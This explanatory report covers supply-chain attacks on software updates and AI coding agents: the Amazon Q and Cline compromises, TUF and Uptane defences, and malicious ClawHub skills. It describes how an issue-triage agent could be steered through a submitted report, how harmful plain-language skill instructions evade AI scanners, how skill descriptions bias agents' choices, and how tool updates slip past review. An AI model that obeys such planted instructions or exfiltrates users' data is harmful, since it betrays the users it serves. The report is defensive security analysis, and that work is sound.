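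The intruder had stolen an access token for the project's source code on GitHub. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the incident to a token with inappropriate permissions in the settings of an automated build service. A companion notice (AWS, 2025) explains that the intruder extracted the token from the build environment. The intruder then used it to add malicious code to the official repository, and Amazon's release process automatically included that code in the next version.

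The hacker dated the insertion to 13 July and the release to 17 July, according to Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection*. It is less clear when Amazon withdrew the version. CyberInsider reported that version 1.85.0 replaced it on 19 July, after at least 48 hours. AWS's notices don't date the replacement, but the first, from the evening of 23 July, mentions that 1.85.0 was already out. The malicious version was therefore available for between two days and a week.

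AWS revoked and replaced the credentials, removed the code and withdrew version 1.84.0. On 23 July it said that an attempted code modification had not affected any users. On 25 July it updated the notice to acknowledge that users had received the malicious code, but said a syntax error had kept it from running. The hacker reportedly made the code defective on purpose, to protest the security of AI coding tools, but whether or not that is true, no security check prevented the damage.

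Amazon's automated tests were unlikely to find the problem because, according to CyberInsider, the script that fetched the malicious instructions ran only in production environments. AWS (2026) later dealt with related misconfigurations in the build settings of other projects. It replaced credentials, audited all its open-source repositories and found no sign that any other actor had exploited the misconfigurations.

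### Cline, February 2026

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers can install as an editor extension or a command-line program. Users downloaded the command-line package from npm about 90,000 times a week, according to a report collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February 2026, somebody used a stolen npm publishing token to release version 2.3.0 of the cline package. The only change from version 2.2.3 was an installation script that also installed OpenClaw, another open-source AI agent, according to GitHub Advisory Database's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026). OpenClaw itself was not malicious, but the same script could have installed anything.

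Cline published a corrected version at 11:23 a.m. and deprecated the bad one at 11:30, about eight hours after its release. It also revoked the token that day. Deprecation warns users about a version but doesn't delete it, and the package file was still available when the security company Endor Labs wrote its analysis. Another security company, StepSecurity, had detected the suspicious release 14 minutes after publication.

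Cline should have disabled the token eight days earlier. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) traces the theft to an AI agent that the company had set up in December to sort incoming problem reports. Anyone with a GitHub account could send the agent text, and its settings allowed it to run commands. An attacker could therefore steer the agent with a report, then reach the publishing credentials through a cache the agent shared with the job that built nightly test versions.

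Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the weakness on 1 January. Cline did not act until Khan published it on 9 February, but then removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes and began to replace its credentials. Staff deleted the wrong npm token. The page they checked showed no active tokens for the organisation, but it did not list the exposed one.

The company's credentials for publishing nightly test versions also had the same access as those for production releases, The Hacker News (2026) reported. An attacker who gained access to the nightly job could therefore publish to everyone who used the ordinary package.

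### What TUF would have changed

TUF would probably have stopped the Cline release if the company had kept its targets keys away from the build system. The attacker could still have used the npm token to upload version 2.3.0, but clients would have rejected it because it had no signed entry in the targets file. Requiring signatures from two of three keys would have protected Cline even if the attacker had also stolen one developer's key.

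The nightly versions would still have needed an online key. Cline could have delegated only a "nightly/" folder to that key and kept the ordinary releases under offline keys. Someone who stole the online key could then have attacked only people who had chosen to run nightly versions. For those users, this departs from TUF's rule on online keys, so Cline would have had to warn them about the extra risk.

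TUF would also have made the failed revocation easier to notice. Its clients trust only the keys listed in the current metadata, so a forgotten key stops working if the publisher leaves it off the list. Cline's staff could still have removed the wrong key, but anyone could have read the signed list and seen that the exposed key was still there.

After the attack, Cline switched to short-lived credentials that its build job obtains for each release. Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* suggests that such a process already existed and that the old token bypassed it, while Cline's notice implies that the change came after the attack. Either way, a safer process gives little protection while an old token can still publish. Short-lived credentials prevent a thief from using a token eight days after stealing it, but they would not stop an attacker who can run code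 inside the release job, as the TanStack attack showed.

The Amazon Q release is a harder case for TUF because the intruder stole permission to change the source code, not to sign releases. If Amazon's build process had signed its own output, a TUF client would have accepted version 1.84.0, because it would have had a valid signature, a correct hash, a future expiry date and a higher version number. Requiring a threshold of signatures would not have helped if several automated jobs had each signed the same output.

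Keeping the targets keys offline would have given the keyholders a chance to stop the release, but only if they examined it before signing. By the hacker's account, the malicious change had been in the public repository for four days when Amazon released it. Signers who only confirmed that the file came from Amazon's build system would have approved it. Requiring two reviewers for every source change and using a build token that could not write to the repository would have addressed the problem more directly. AWS advises limiting such permissions and not automatically building changes proposed by outsiders.

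The 2010 threat model explains this result because it assumes that publishers manage their code securely, which was not true at Amazon. The intruder could get arbitrary code into a signed release, which Samuel and colleagues would count as equivalent to stealing the signing keys. TUF limits what a thief can do with some of the keys, but controlling an automated build can amount to having all the keys needed for a release.

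TUF would still have been useful once Amazon discovered the problem. Amazon could have signed a new targets file without version 1.84.0. If timestamps expired after 24 hours, an attacker could not have hidden that file from regular users for more than a day. TUF would not have removed copies people had already installed. AWS had to ask those users to update, even though the malicious code could not run.

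### Replacing a signature scheme

An attacker who finds a mathematical weakness in a signature scheme may be able to forge signatures without stealing a key. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, and they say the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies had planned to move their systems to those standards several years from now but will now do so by the middle of 2027.

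Their statement names no algorithms, so it does not show whether the weaknesses affect any scheme used to sign software updates. More generally, an updater must be able to replace its signature scheme, possibly at short notice.

TUF lets a publisher use keys of different types because its metadata labels each key with a signature scheme. The specification describes RSA, Ed25519 and ECDSA, and publishers can add their own schemes. If a publisher uses one key of each of these three types and requires two signatures, an advance against elliptic curves in general could give an attacker both signatures, because Ed25519 and ECDSA both use elliptic curves. To survive such an advance, a publisher needs to keep the number of keys from each mathematical family below the threshold.

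To replace the signing scheme safely, the publisher must first release a client program that can check the new scheme. Existing clients will verify that program with the old scheme. The publisher can then publish a root file that lists the new keys and is signed under both the old and the new rules. If it publishes the root file first, clients that do not understand the new scheme cannot verify the file and will stop updating.

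Machines that are offline during the change will still have to use the old signature scheme to check the link between the old and new root files when they return. If attackers can forge the old scheme's signatures by then, they can send a false root file that these machines will accept. A publisher therefore has to finish the change before forgery becomes practical, and machines that miss the change will need a new root file from outside the update system.

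## Uptane: updating cars whose own components may be compromised

TUF protects one client that checks its own updates. A car contains many small computers, which run the brakes, locks, engine and displays, and an attacker may already control one of them. Some of these computers are too weak to check more than one signature. The computers share internal networks with no built-in security, so a compromised one can tamper with messages between the others.

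Kuppusamy, Brown and colleagues, in *Uptane* (2016), adapted TUF to these conditions. They first sketched a version that changed TUF little, and found that an attacker could make a car fail without stealing any keys, by tampering with messages inside the car. Their final design grew into the Uptane Standard, whose latest version in June 2026 was 2.1.0.

### Two repositories that must agree

The image repository holds the software for every component in files called images. People manage it and sign its list of images with offline keys, perhaps once or twice a month. Suppliers can sign for the components they make. Every car receives the same metadata from this repository.

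The director repository is an automated service that selects what each car should install. It keeps a database of every car's components and signs new instructions whenever a car requests them. Each instruction links a component's serial number to the name, size and hash of one image. Signing on request requires most of the repository's keys to be online, so the manufacturer can withdraw a faulty version immediately, without fetching any offline keys.

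A component that makes the full check installs an image only if both repositories list the same name, size and hash. Suppose a car has a brake controller that makes the full check and a dashboard display that checks only the director's instructions. This is what an attacker who can also tamper with messages inside the car could do:

| Keys the attacker has | Brake controller | Dashboard display |
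|---|---|---|
| None | Block updates | Block updates |
| Director's online keys | Choose among genuine images | Install any software |
| Image repository's keys | Nothing more, unless the director selects a malicious image | Nothing more, unless the director selects a malicious image |
| Both | Install any software | Install any software |

An attacker with the director's keys can also keep telling cars to stay on their current versions. The image repository's metadata also limits which genuine images the attacker can choose. A hardware identifier prevents a brake controller from accepting software for a different model, and a release counter prevents it from accepting an image with a lower number than its current one. If the manufacturer raises the counter only when going back would be dangerous, the director can still restore other recent versions.

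Uptane's *Deployment Best Practices* treats the theft of image-signing keys as more serious than a break-in at the director, even though the thief still needs the director to select the malicious image. Staff might cause this by mistaking the image for an ordinary release and adding it to the director's database. The Standard doesn't cover attacks on the build process or malware inside a trusted package, so a release like Amazon Q's could pass both checks.

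### One update, from report to installation

Suppose a car runs version 7 of its brake software and version 4 of its dashboard software. The brake supplier then releases version 8, which sends warnings in a new format that only version 5 of the dashboard software can display. The manufacturer adds both new images to the image repository, tries them on test cars, and updates the director's database.

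Each component in the car signs a version report with its own key. The report gives the component's serial number, the name, size and hash of its installed image, the latest time the component could verify, and any attack it has detected. It also contains a number that changes every update cycle, so nobody can submit the same report twice. The primary, the component that handles updates for the whole car, collects these reports, signs the collection and sends it to the director.

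The director compares the reports with its database. It checks the signatures and looks for missing components and reused numbers. It then works out which images are compatible and signs instructions for this car to install brake version 8 and dashboard version 5.

The primary does the full check. It verifies the time, then the director's metadata, then the image repository's metadata, and compares the two descriptions of each image. It confirms that every component listed in the instructions is in the car. If everything matches, it downloads the images and passes them on.

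The other components, called secondaries, also check the update themselves. The brake controller repeats the full check. The dashboard does the partial check, which covers the signature, version number and expiry date of the director's instructions, and then the hash of the image. Each component installs its image when conditions are safe, such as when the car is parked, and signs a new report. If a check fails, the component reports the error instead of installing the image.

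A component that makes only the partial check cannot securely replace a stolen director key on its own. The deployment guide therefore suggests that manufacturers consider recalling cars to a dealership after a break-in at the director.

### Secure time and freeze attacks

Expiry dates limit freeze attacks only if a component has the correct time, and many car components have no reliable clock. In the 2016 design, each component sends a random number to a time server, which signs the current time together with that number. An attacker cannot reuse an old response because it contains a different number.

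Since version 2.0.0, manufacturers have been able to choose their own time source. The guide recommends a secured form of the protocol that most computers use to set their clocks over the internet, and advises against GPS because attackers often fake its civilian signals. An attacker who steals the time source's key could set components' clocks far ahead, making all current metadata look expired. The components would then reject the correct time, because they refuse any time earlier than one they have already accepted. To recover, the manufacturer replaces the key through the root file and the components reset their clocks, much as TUF clients delete inflated version numbers after a fast-forward attack.

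*A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework* (2024), by Lorch, Larraz and colleagues, describes a way around this protection that requires no stolen keys. The attacker blocks the time messages, which stops the component's clock, and keeps replaying the last instructions, which then never expire. The Standard does not clearly require a component to stop the update when no valid time arrives, and the deployment guide gives conflicting advice. The Uptane project acknowledged the findings, but the wording of version 2.1.0 still allows a component to rely on the last time value it verified.

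Stopping the update would make the problem visible, though it would not deliver the missing software. The director can also check for a stopped clock, because every version report includes the component's latest verified time. If the attacker also blocks the reports, the manufacturer can at least see that the car has stopped sending them.

### Partial and mixed installation

An attacker inside the car could let the brake update through and block the dashboard update. The car would then have brake version 8 and dashboard version 4, and the driver would not see the new brake warnings. A power failure halfway through the update could have the same result. Uptane cannot prevent this, but the next version reports should reveal it. Until they arrive, the director should avoid sending anything that conflicts with the car's last known versions.

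An attacker might also send different instructions to different components, such as today's instructions to the brake controller and last week's to the dashboard. To prevent this, the 2016 paper proposes that the primary broadcast the same metadata to all components at once. The later deployment guide says that broadcasting helps but cannot guarantee that every component receives the same version. In the analysis by Lorch and colleagues, an attacker on the internal network could still cause an incompatible combination without any keys.

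Manufacturers who want either all the updates installed or none can use a two-step procedure. A coordinating component signals the others to prepare their updates, then signals them to switch only when all are ready. Each component needs enough storage to keep the old image, and the procedure fails if the coordinator is compromised or breaks down permanently.

### What stays protected when a component is compromised

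Uptane's threat model assumes an attacker can read and change messages outside and inside the car. The attacker may also control one of the two repositories, with any keys stored there, and either the primary or a secondary in a given car. Uptane doesn't promise protection if the attacker controls both repositories, or both a primary and a secondary in the same car.

If the attacker controls the dashboard, the brake controller still rejects any image unless both repositories have approved it. The dashboard also lacks the brake controller's key, so it cannot sign a report on the controller's behalf. However, Uptane protects only the brake controller's software and does not authenticate the ordinary messages between components, so a compromised dashboard may still be able to send false commands.

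A compromised primary can withhold updates from the whole car, but it cannot forge the repositories' signatures. Kuppusamy and colleagues warned that if the attacker also had the director's keys, components that made only the partial check would accept malware. Lorch and colleagues showed that an attacker with the director's keys and access to the internal network can do this without controlling the primary, by sending false instructions straight to the dashboard.

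That weakens the 2016 paper's advice that components not critical to safety can use the partial check without much loss of security. An attacker who takes over the dashboard this way gains access to its network, which the brakes may also use.

Lorch and colleagues used automated tools to test eight security properties against a range of attackers, and found six new weaknesses and five known ones. Their model car had one primary and two secondaries, and they concentrated on secondaries that make the partial check, so the results provide less evidence about components that make the full check. They found no complete, freely available implementation of Uptane to test. The implementation in Automotive Grade Linux, an operating system that several large carmakers use, left out parts of the metadata check.

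### Choosing versions for a fleet of agents

A company with 200 developers could run a director for their coding agents. Authors would sign skills and tools with offline keys, and the director would decide which versions each machine should have. Uptane's guide describes a similar arrangement for car rental firms, in which the manufacturer signs the images and the rental firm runs the director. In a stricter version, the manufacturer's director must also approve updates. That makes it harder for an attacker to force a bad combination on the cars, but updates have to wait for both approvals.

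Much of this would carry over to agents. If someone stole a publishing token and used it to publish a release, as in the Cline attack, the company's machines would not install that release until the director listed it. This would help only if somebody reviewed releases before listing them. The company could also withdraw a bad skill from all 200 machines at their next check.

The comparison is weaker for knowing what belongs on each machine. A car has a known set of components with one image each, and the manufacturer can test them together. Agents keep gaining skills, and the written instructions in one skill may change how an agent uses another. Nobody has a complete list of such conflicts for the director to consult.

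The comparison fails when an agent writes its own changes. After the web shop's agent edits run_tests.sh, the file no longer matches any signed image. If the director replaced it with the author's version, that would undo the repair. Accepting whatever hash the machine reported would give up the protection of the second repository. The company could have a person review and sign each edit, but an agent may make several a day.

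Uptane has a related problem with settings that the director creates for a single car, because nobody can sign them offline in advance. According to the guide, an attacker who takes over the director can change these settings too, and components critical to security should use the image repository. A server that automatically signed agents' edits would carry the same risk.

The company would also have to protect the files that tell each machine which repositories to trust. The guide notes that a car owner could replace these files and take updates from somewhere else, unless the manufacturer locks them in secure hardware. An agent with permission to edit them could do the same.

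### What a signed report proves

The signature on a version report shows whose key signed it but doesn't prove that the report is true. If an attacker controls the dashboard and its key, the dashboard can run malware while reporting the hash of version 5. The deployment guide suggests looking for unusual patterns in past reports, but acknowledges that an attacker with the key can send false reports.

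Attackers could also misuse genuine reports. Lorch and colleagues described an attacker who intercepts a report before it reaches the director and delivers it later. The director has not received that report's number before, so it accepts outdated information about the car. Version 2.1.0 addresses this by having the director also check the time in each report.

Similarly, if a harness reports the hashes of an agent's tools and skills, a modified harness can report the original hashes. Even an accurate report may soon be out of date, because the agent can change a script a minute after the harness sends the report. A car component needs to sign a new report only after installing an image.

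Moving the reporting key into secure hardware would not solve the problem. As in the Red Hat break-in, an intruder who could not copy the key could still ask the hardware to sign something false. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in many computers, can do more because it signs a record of what the machine loaded. As the machine starts, each program hashes the next one before running it and sends the hash to the chip. The chip combines each hash with its previous record:

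new record = hash(old record, hash of the next program)

Software can add to this record but cannot remove anything from it without restarting the machine. The company's server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it together with the record. If the system is set up to measure the harness before it starts, a modified harness will produce a different record and cannot substitute the original hash. The signed record could also help after a break-in. Uptane's guide recommends repairing compromised cars by hand because, without trusted hardware such as a TPM, it is hard to be sure a remote update has worked.

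The chip's record covers only what the system measured, at the time it measured it. An attacker who takes over the harness while it runs may leave the record unchanged. Many systems measure programs but not text files, so the record could omit SKILL.md and the agent's memory. It would also omit a model on the provider's servers. If the system measures the edited run_tests.sh, the company will know exactly which version the agent is using, but not whether the edit was sensible.

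## ClawHub: malicious skills in an open registry

ClawHub, the official skill registry for OpenClaw, let almost anyone publish, whereas TUF and Uptane both start from a list of authorised publishers. OpenClaw is the open-source agent that the hijacked Cline release installed, and it can run commands, manage files and send messages for its user. ClawHub opened in January 2026, and attackers arrived within weeks. The registry grew from fewer than 2,000 skills at its opening to nearly 50,000 by April, according to Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026).

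### What a skill can do once installed

An OpenClaw skill has the same structure as the web shop's testing skill. Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026) explain in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* that the agent first sees only short details about each skill, such as its name and description. It loads the full instructions when a skill seems to suit the task.

An installed skill runs with the agent's permissions. According to the security company Snyk (2026), these include running commands, reading and changing files, reading stored passwords and access keys, sending email and chat messages, and writing to memory that lasts between sessions. OpenClaw did not sandbox skills by default, so a weather skill had the same access as one that managed the user's email.

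Anyone with a SKILL.md file and a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill on ClawHub. The registry required no signature or security review.

### What the published counts cover

The security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and published its results on 1 February. Koi (2026) found 341 malicious skills and attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. An OpenClaw agent helped with the audit, and the researcher Oren Yomtov checked every finding.

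The ClawHavoc skills posed as cryptocurrency wallet trackers, video summarisers, automatic updaters and similar tools. Their instructions told users to install a "prerequisite" that was malware. On Macs it stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Another 29 skills had names similar to that of ClawHub's command-line program, to catch people who mistyped it.

The other six skills included a weather tool that sent the agent's access keys to an outside server. Two more performed real market searches, but using them gave an attacker control of the machine.

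Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc* (2026), a report from a Chinese security company's emergency response team, gives a much higher figure of 1,184 malicious packages by 5 February. Antiy counted packages in the registry's upload history, including many that ClawHub had already removed. It also counted malicious packages outside the main campaign, such as the weather tool.

Attackers kept uploading malicious skills after Koi's audit. According to Antiy's timeline, the busiest account released 354 on 31 January and had released a total of 677 by 5 February.

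Koi's figure therefore estimates the share of malicious skills a user would have found on ClawHub at the start of February, about one in eight. Antiy's figure measures how much the attackers had uploaded. Converting it to a percentage would require the total number of packages in the upload history.

Other counts use different definitions. They include one from Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (2026) and one from a scan of several platforms that Bhardwaj (2026) cites in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*.

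| Source | Result | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Koi, 1 February | 341 of 2,857 (12%) | Malicious skills listed on ClawHub |
| Antiy CERT, 5 February | 1,184 | Malicious packages in ClawHub's upload history |
| Koi, 16 February | 824 | Malicious skills found as ClawHub grew to over 10,700 |
| Snyk, February | 534 (13.4% of those audited) | Skills with at least one critical security issue |
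| Scan cited by Bhardwaj, February | 157 of 98,380 (0.16%) | Confirmed malicious skills on several platforms |

A critical security issue may be an honest author's mistake, so Snyk's 13.4% is not a rate of malicious skills. The 0.16% comes from a much larger set of skills and counts only those confirmed as malicious. The same skill can appear in several counts, so adding them would overstate the total. These counts include a later one of more than 575 by the security company Acronis, which Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*.

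### Scanning with VirusTotal, and what got through

ClawHub first relied on user reports. Anyone with an account could report a skill, and the registry automatically hid any skill that three different users had reported. Someone with three accounts could therefore hide a legitimate skill. Staff removed malicious skills by hand, but on 5 February Antiy could still access 60 packages from one attacker, which had been downloaded 14,285 times in total.

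Later that month, OpenClaw announced a partnership with VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, as The Hacker News reported in *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026). The announcement from OpenClaw describes the process:

1. ClawHub packs the skill's files in a standard way and computes a hash of the package.
2. It looks up the hash in VirusTotal's database.
3. If VirusTotal has no AI analysis of that package, ClawHub uploads it, and an AI model examines the instructions and any scripts they refer to.
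4. ClawHub approves a skill with a benign verdict, adds a warning to a suspicious one, and blocks downloads of a malicious one.
5. It scans every active skill again each day.

The package includes details of its publisher, so the same malicious skill uploaded from a different account would have a different hash, and a hash lookup alone would miss it. This makes the AI analysis important. VirusTotal (2026) used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to judge what a skill would do, rather than what its author claimed. OpenClaw cautioned that scanning was "not a silver bullet", particularly against harmful instructions written in ordinary language.

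Unit 42 (2026), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined ClawHub between February and May. By then the registry also had its own scanner, ClawScan, but Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked.

Two of them installed password-stealing software on Macs. They used the same kind of false prerequisite as ClawHavoc, more than three months after Koi had described it. ClawHub's automated audit had passed one and given no verdict on the other. A third skill contained a file too large for many scanners to examine. Another security company, JFrog, had exposed this skill in March, but users could still download it in mid-May.

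The last two skills used agents for financial schemes. One posed as a financial adviser and made the agent recommend products through links that earned the skill's publisher a commission. The skill fetched the list of products from the publisher's server each time, so the publisher could change the recommendations without changing the skill. The other got agents to pool their users' cryptocurrency for the launch of a new token. The operator bought the token first at the lowest price and could later sell to outside buyers who mistook the agents' activity for real demand.

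OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts. On 1 June, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would also help screen skills. The five cases show that the earlier screening had gaps, but they don't show how often malicious skills got through.

### Harmful instructions without harmful code

By October, VirusTotal had data on 35,878 skills submitted to its service. Its *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) classifies 6,637 of them (18.5%) as malicious, though submissions to a malware scanner are not a random sample of what users install. Of the malicious skills, 62% contained no malicious code and were harmful because of their plain-language instructions.

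Such instructions can be hard to tell from legitimate ones. One skill for writing sales emails told the agent to send a blind copy of every message, with a research spreadsheet, to an outside address. A company that archives its email might give its agent a similar instruction. The difference is who owns the address and whether the user agreed, which the wording doesn't reveal.

Scanners can also mistake harmless skills for malicious ones. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, ran NVIDIA's open-source scanner on 107 skills, plugins and configurations at their small firm. It produced 276 serious warnings, none of which pointed to a malicious file. Some came from skills that quoted a common attack phrase to tell the agent to ignore it. The scanner did block nine of the ten malicious skills the firm planted as a test. The firm had switched off the scanner's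 optional AI review, which might have handled the quotations better.

Careful reading should help in most cases, because only 90 of the 6,637 malicious skills (1.4%) hid their instructions from a human reader. In the others, the instructions or code were visible, though often worded to look routine. VirusTotal recommends reading the original file instead of the formatted web page. It also recommends requiring the user's approval before a skill can change an agent's memory, because instructions stored there can remain after the skill is removed.

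Saha and colleagues tested how well automated review handles disguised instructions. They built a local copy of a ClawHub-style scanning system and chose 47 skills that it classed as clean. They made two harmful versions of each, 94 in all, by adding a single harmful instruction. The system flagged every one but classed only 68.2% as malicious. Under ClawHub's rules, the rest would have stayed available with a warning.

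The researchers then disguised the instructions in four ways. Depending on the method, between 36.5% and 100% of the harmful versions escaped blocking. Asking the AI reviewer to approve the skill hardly helped. Rewording the instruction in harmless-sounding language worked in 73.9% of cases, and the most successful method exploited the fact that the reviewer read only part of a long file. The researchers recommend that registries review whole files and treat suspicious skills more strictly.

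Other registries have similar problems. Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* describes a campaign that began in July 2026 and copied popular Claude Code skills. One fake passed three security scans and was still listed on the registry skills.sh.

### Descriptions that influence the agent's choice

An attacker also needs agents to choose the malicious skill over its competitors. The agent relies heavily on the description, which the publisher writes.

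Saha and colleagues measured the effect of the wording using 100 popular ClawHub skills, 20 from each of five categories, including email, travel and tax. They made four variants of each skill by adding one sentence to its description. Depending on the variant, the sentence exaggerated the skill's abilities, pushed the agent to use it, said that it was actively maintained, or called it secure and trustworthy. The variants worked exactly like the originals.

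In each trial, an agent received a task that suited the skill and chose between the original and one variant. Five tasks per skill gave 100 × 4 × 5 = 2,000 trials for each of four models. On average, the agents chose the variant in 77.6% of trials, compared with about half if the extra sentence had made no difference. All four models preferred the variants, and Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-235B chose them in more than 80% of trials. Sentences that exaggerated the skill's abilities or used pushy language had the largest effects.

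Real agents may have more than two skills to choose from, and they may use newer models than the ones in this test, which also included GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5. All four added sentences were promotional, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from the longer description alone. Still, a publisher can call a skill secure without evidence, and the agents tended to favour skills described that way.

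Wording can also move a skill up the search results. The researchers added text about 1% as long as an average SKILL.md file to make each skill match a chosen search more closely. When they ranked each altered skill against the 20 popular skills in its category, it reached the top ten in 80% of cases.

ClawHub's ranking also takes popularity into account. The researchers imitated it with this formula:

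score = match in words + match in meaning + 0.08 × log(1 + downloads)

Because of the logarithm, the first few hundred downloads raise the score much more than the next few hundred. With 579 downloads, the average in a sample of ClawHub skills, the altered versions beat the originals in 74% of cases. In a separate test based on newly published skills, altered versions with no downloads won 94% of comparisons at launch but only 40% an hour later. Popularity therefore gives some protection, though Antiy's 60 malicious packages also had thousands of downloads.

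### Declared capabilities, lockfiles and trust levels

Most scanners look for signs of harm. Bhardwaj proposes SkillFortify, which also checks whether a skill can access anything its publisher has not declared.

The publisher states whether the skill needs no access, read access, write access or admin access to each kind of resource. The web shop's testing skill might declare read access to the project's files and no access to the network. SkillFortify examines the skill without running it and estimates the most access it could use. If run_tests.sh contained a command to send files to a server, the estimate would exceed the declaration and the skill would fail the check. Bhardwaj proves that a skill that passes cannot exceed its declared access if the analysis correctly represents what the skill can do.

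SkillFortify also produces a lockfile, which records the exact versions a team has chosen to install, hashes that detect tampering, and each skill's analysis result and trust score. A solver creates it by looking for a combination of versions that meets every skill's requirements and the team's limits on access. With 1,000 connected items, this took a median of 27 milliseconds.

The trust score combines evidence about a skill's provenance, behaviour, community and history. Bhardwaj defines four trust levels, adapted from SLSA's, from L1 (basic provenance) to L4 (formal verification). Scores multiply along a chain of dependencies, so a skill scoring 0.9 that depends on a tool scoring 0.8 ends up with 0.72. A skill's score also falls when nobody maintains it. Extra positive evidence can never lower a score, so if the community evidence includes downloads or ratings, an attacker could benefit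 from faking them.

Bhardwaj tested SkillFortify on 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills. It raised no false alarms and had an F1 score of 96.15%. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of malicious skills detected):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

SkillFortify had a precision of 100% and an F1 score of 96.15%, which together give a recall of 92.6%. It therefore detected 250 of the 270 malicious skills and missed 20.

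There were no false alarms among the 270 harmless skills, but the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.1% (about 3 divided by 270). At that rate, a registry the size of ClawHub in May, with some 64,000 skills, would produce about 700 false alarms. The test may also understate the rate on real registries, because its harmless skills came from carefully selected sources and real registries contain untidy skills like those NVIDIA's scanner misclassified.

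Bhardwaj also reports that the part of SkillFortify that tracks how information flows through a skill detected nothing that simple pattern matching had missed. The test therefore gives little evidence that this analysis finds more malicious skills than pattern matching does, even if the proofs are correct.

Declarations would help most when a skill's access clearly doesn't match its purpose, such as a weather tool that reads the file holding an agent's access keys. They would help much less with the sales email skill, which needs permission to send email and misuses it. The false financial adviser could likewise have declared network access to fetch current prices.

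Enforcement is another gap. Bhardwaj's proof that a skill cannot gain extra authority assumes an environment that restricts each skill to its declared access. OpenClaw did not meet that assumption because it gave every skill the agent's full permissions. Bhardwaj offers a design for enforcing the limits during execution but does not present a tested system. If a skill's plain-language instruction leads the agent to use one of its own tools, the harness must identify which skill prompted the action before it can apply that skill's limits.

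### What publisher signatures would have changed

SkillFortify does not yet sign skills. Whether signing suits packages written in ordinary language is disputed, but publisher signatures alone would have done little to stop ClawHavoc. The attackers used their own accounts, so they could have created their own keys and signed every malicious skill. Even if ClawHub had used TUF, it would have delivered those skills intact.

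Signatures would not have exposed the imitation names either. A skill called "clawhubb" can have a valid signature from the person who registered that name. To detect the imitation, the user's machine would need a record of who publishes the real program. It could have such records for a few well-known publishers, or for those on a company's approved list.

Signatures would have made the clean-up easier. Two accounts uploaded 1,067 of the 1,184 malicious packages Antiy identified. If each account had used one key, ClawHub could have revoked both, and machines that checked for revocations could have disabled the copies already installed. A signed list of banned accounts could have much the same effect. Publisher signatures are more useful when somebody tampers with an honest author's skill after approval.

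Making accounts harder to open would have made the attack more difficult. Antiy traced all 1,184 packages to 12 accounts, so a limit on uploads from new accounts would have forced the attackers to open many more. Sigstore's identity checks alone would not have had this effect, since anyone can register a new email address.

The registry could also have required a second signature from a reviewer. Koi argued that manual review can't keep up once a registry has more than 2,000 skills. Between 1 and 16 February, ClawHub gained about 7,800 skills, or 520 a day. If each review took 15 minutes, reviewing them would take 130 hours a day, or about 16 people working eight hours each, not counting new versions of existing skills. Most open-source projects could not afford that many reviewers, though a large company could.

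A private registry takes far less work to review. If the company with 200 developers approved 50 skills, the first review would take about 12.5 hours at the same pace. The reviewers would then have to examine each new version before the developers' agents received it.

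## Tools and plugins that changed after approval

A tool's approval covers only the version the reviewer saw. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested what happens in seven agents when the publisher releases another version: Google's Gemini CLI, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Claude Code, DeepSeek Harness, OpenCode, Pi and Goose. In all seven, the new code could run with the permissions the user had given the old code, without anyone having to examine it first. The researchers call this the tool update gap.

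Ordinary software has the same weakness. A maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression program used on many Linux systems, spent about two years earning trust before adding a backdoor, which was discovered in 2024. A signature check offers little protection against someone entitled to publish. An admission review doesn't help either if the first version is harmless, unlike the ClawHub skills that were malicious from the start.

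### Harmless first versions and altered updates

The main test used a small tool whose first version only tidied the formatting of a text. The updated version did the same job and kept the same name, description and input format, but it also did something the user had not asked for. The researchers tried three such actions: sending a file of passwords to an outside receiver, placing an order through an online service, and overwriting a research note. The passwords, service and note were made up for the test.

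They compared this attack with three others. In two of the four, the tool's own code carried out the unwanted action, while in the other two, the tool's description contained instructions for the AI model to do it through an extra tool call. The harmful part was either in the tool's first version or added in an update. The table gives the share of the 2,100 planned tasks for each combination in which the unwanted action succeeded.

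| How the action happens | Harmful first version | Harmful update |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's code does it | 0% | 100% |
| The tool's description asks the model to do it | 2.9% | 20.2% |

The 100% is rounded, since the action failed in two of the 2,100 tasks. Users would have had little reason to suspect anything, because they received the correct text in 99.6% of the tasks.

The low figures for harmful first versions come from an admission review that the researchers added, which none of the seven agents includes as a standard installation step. The review used a Cisco scanner and the model GLM-5.3-Flash, and it stopped every first version with harmful code and most with harmful descriptions. The first column therefore shows what one review can achieve, and the second shows how an attacker can get around it by waiting until after approval.

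Harmful descriptions succeeded less often than harmful code because they worked only if the model followed them. In about 70% of the tasks that ran, the model used the tool normally and made no extra call. The scoring also favoured the attack through code. An attack on the research note counted as successful only if it wrote the exact text the researchers had specified. Harmful descriptions changed the note in 42.4% of tasks but wrote the specified text in only 14.4%. Counting any change to the note as a success would raise their overall success rate from 20.2% to about 29.5%, still far below 100%.

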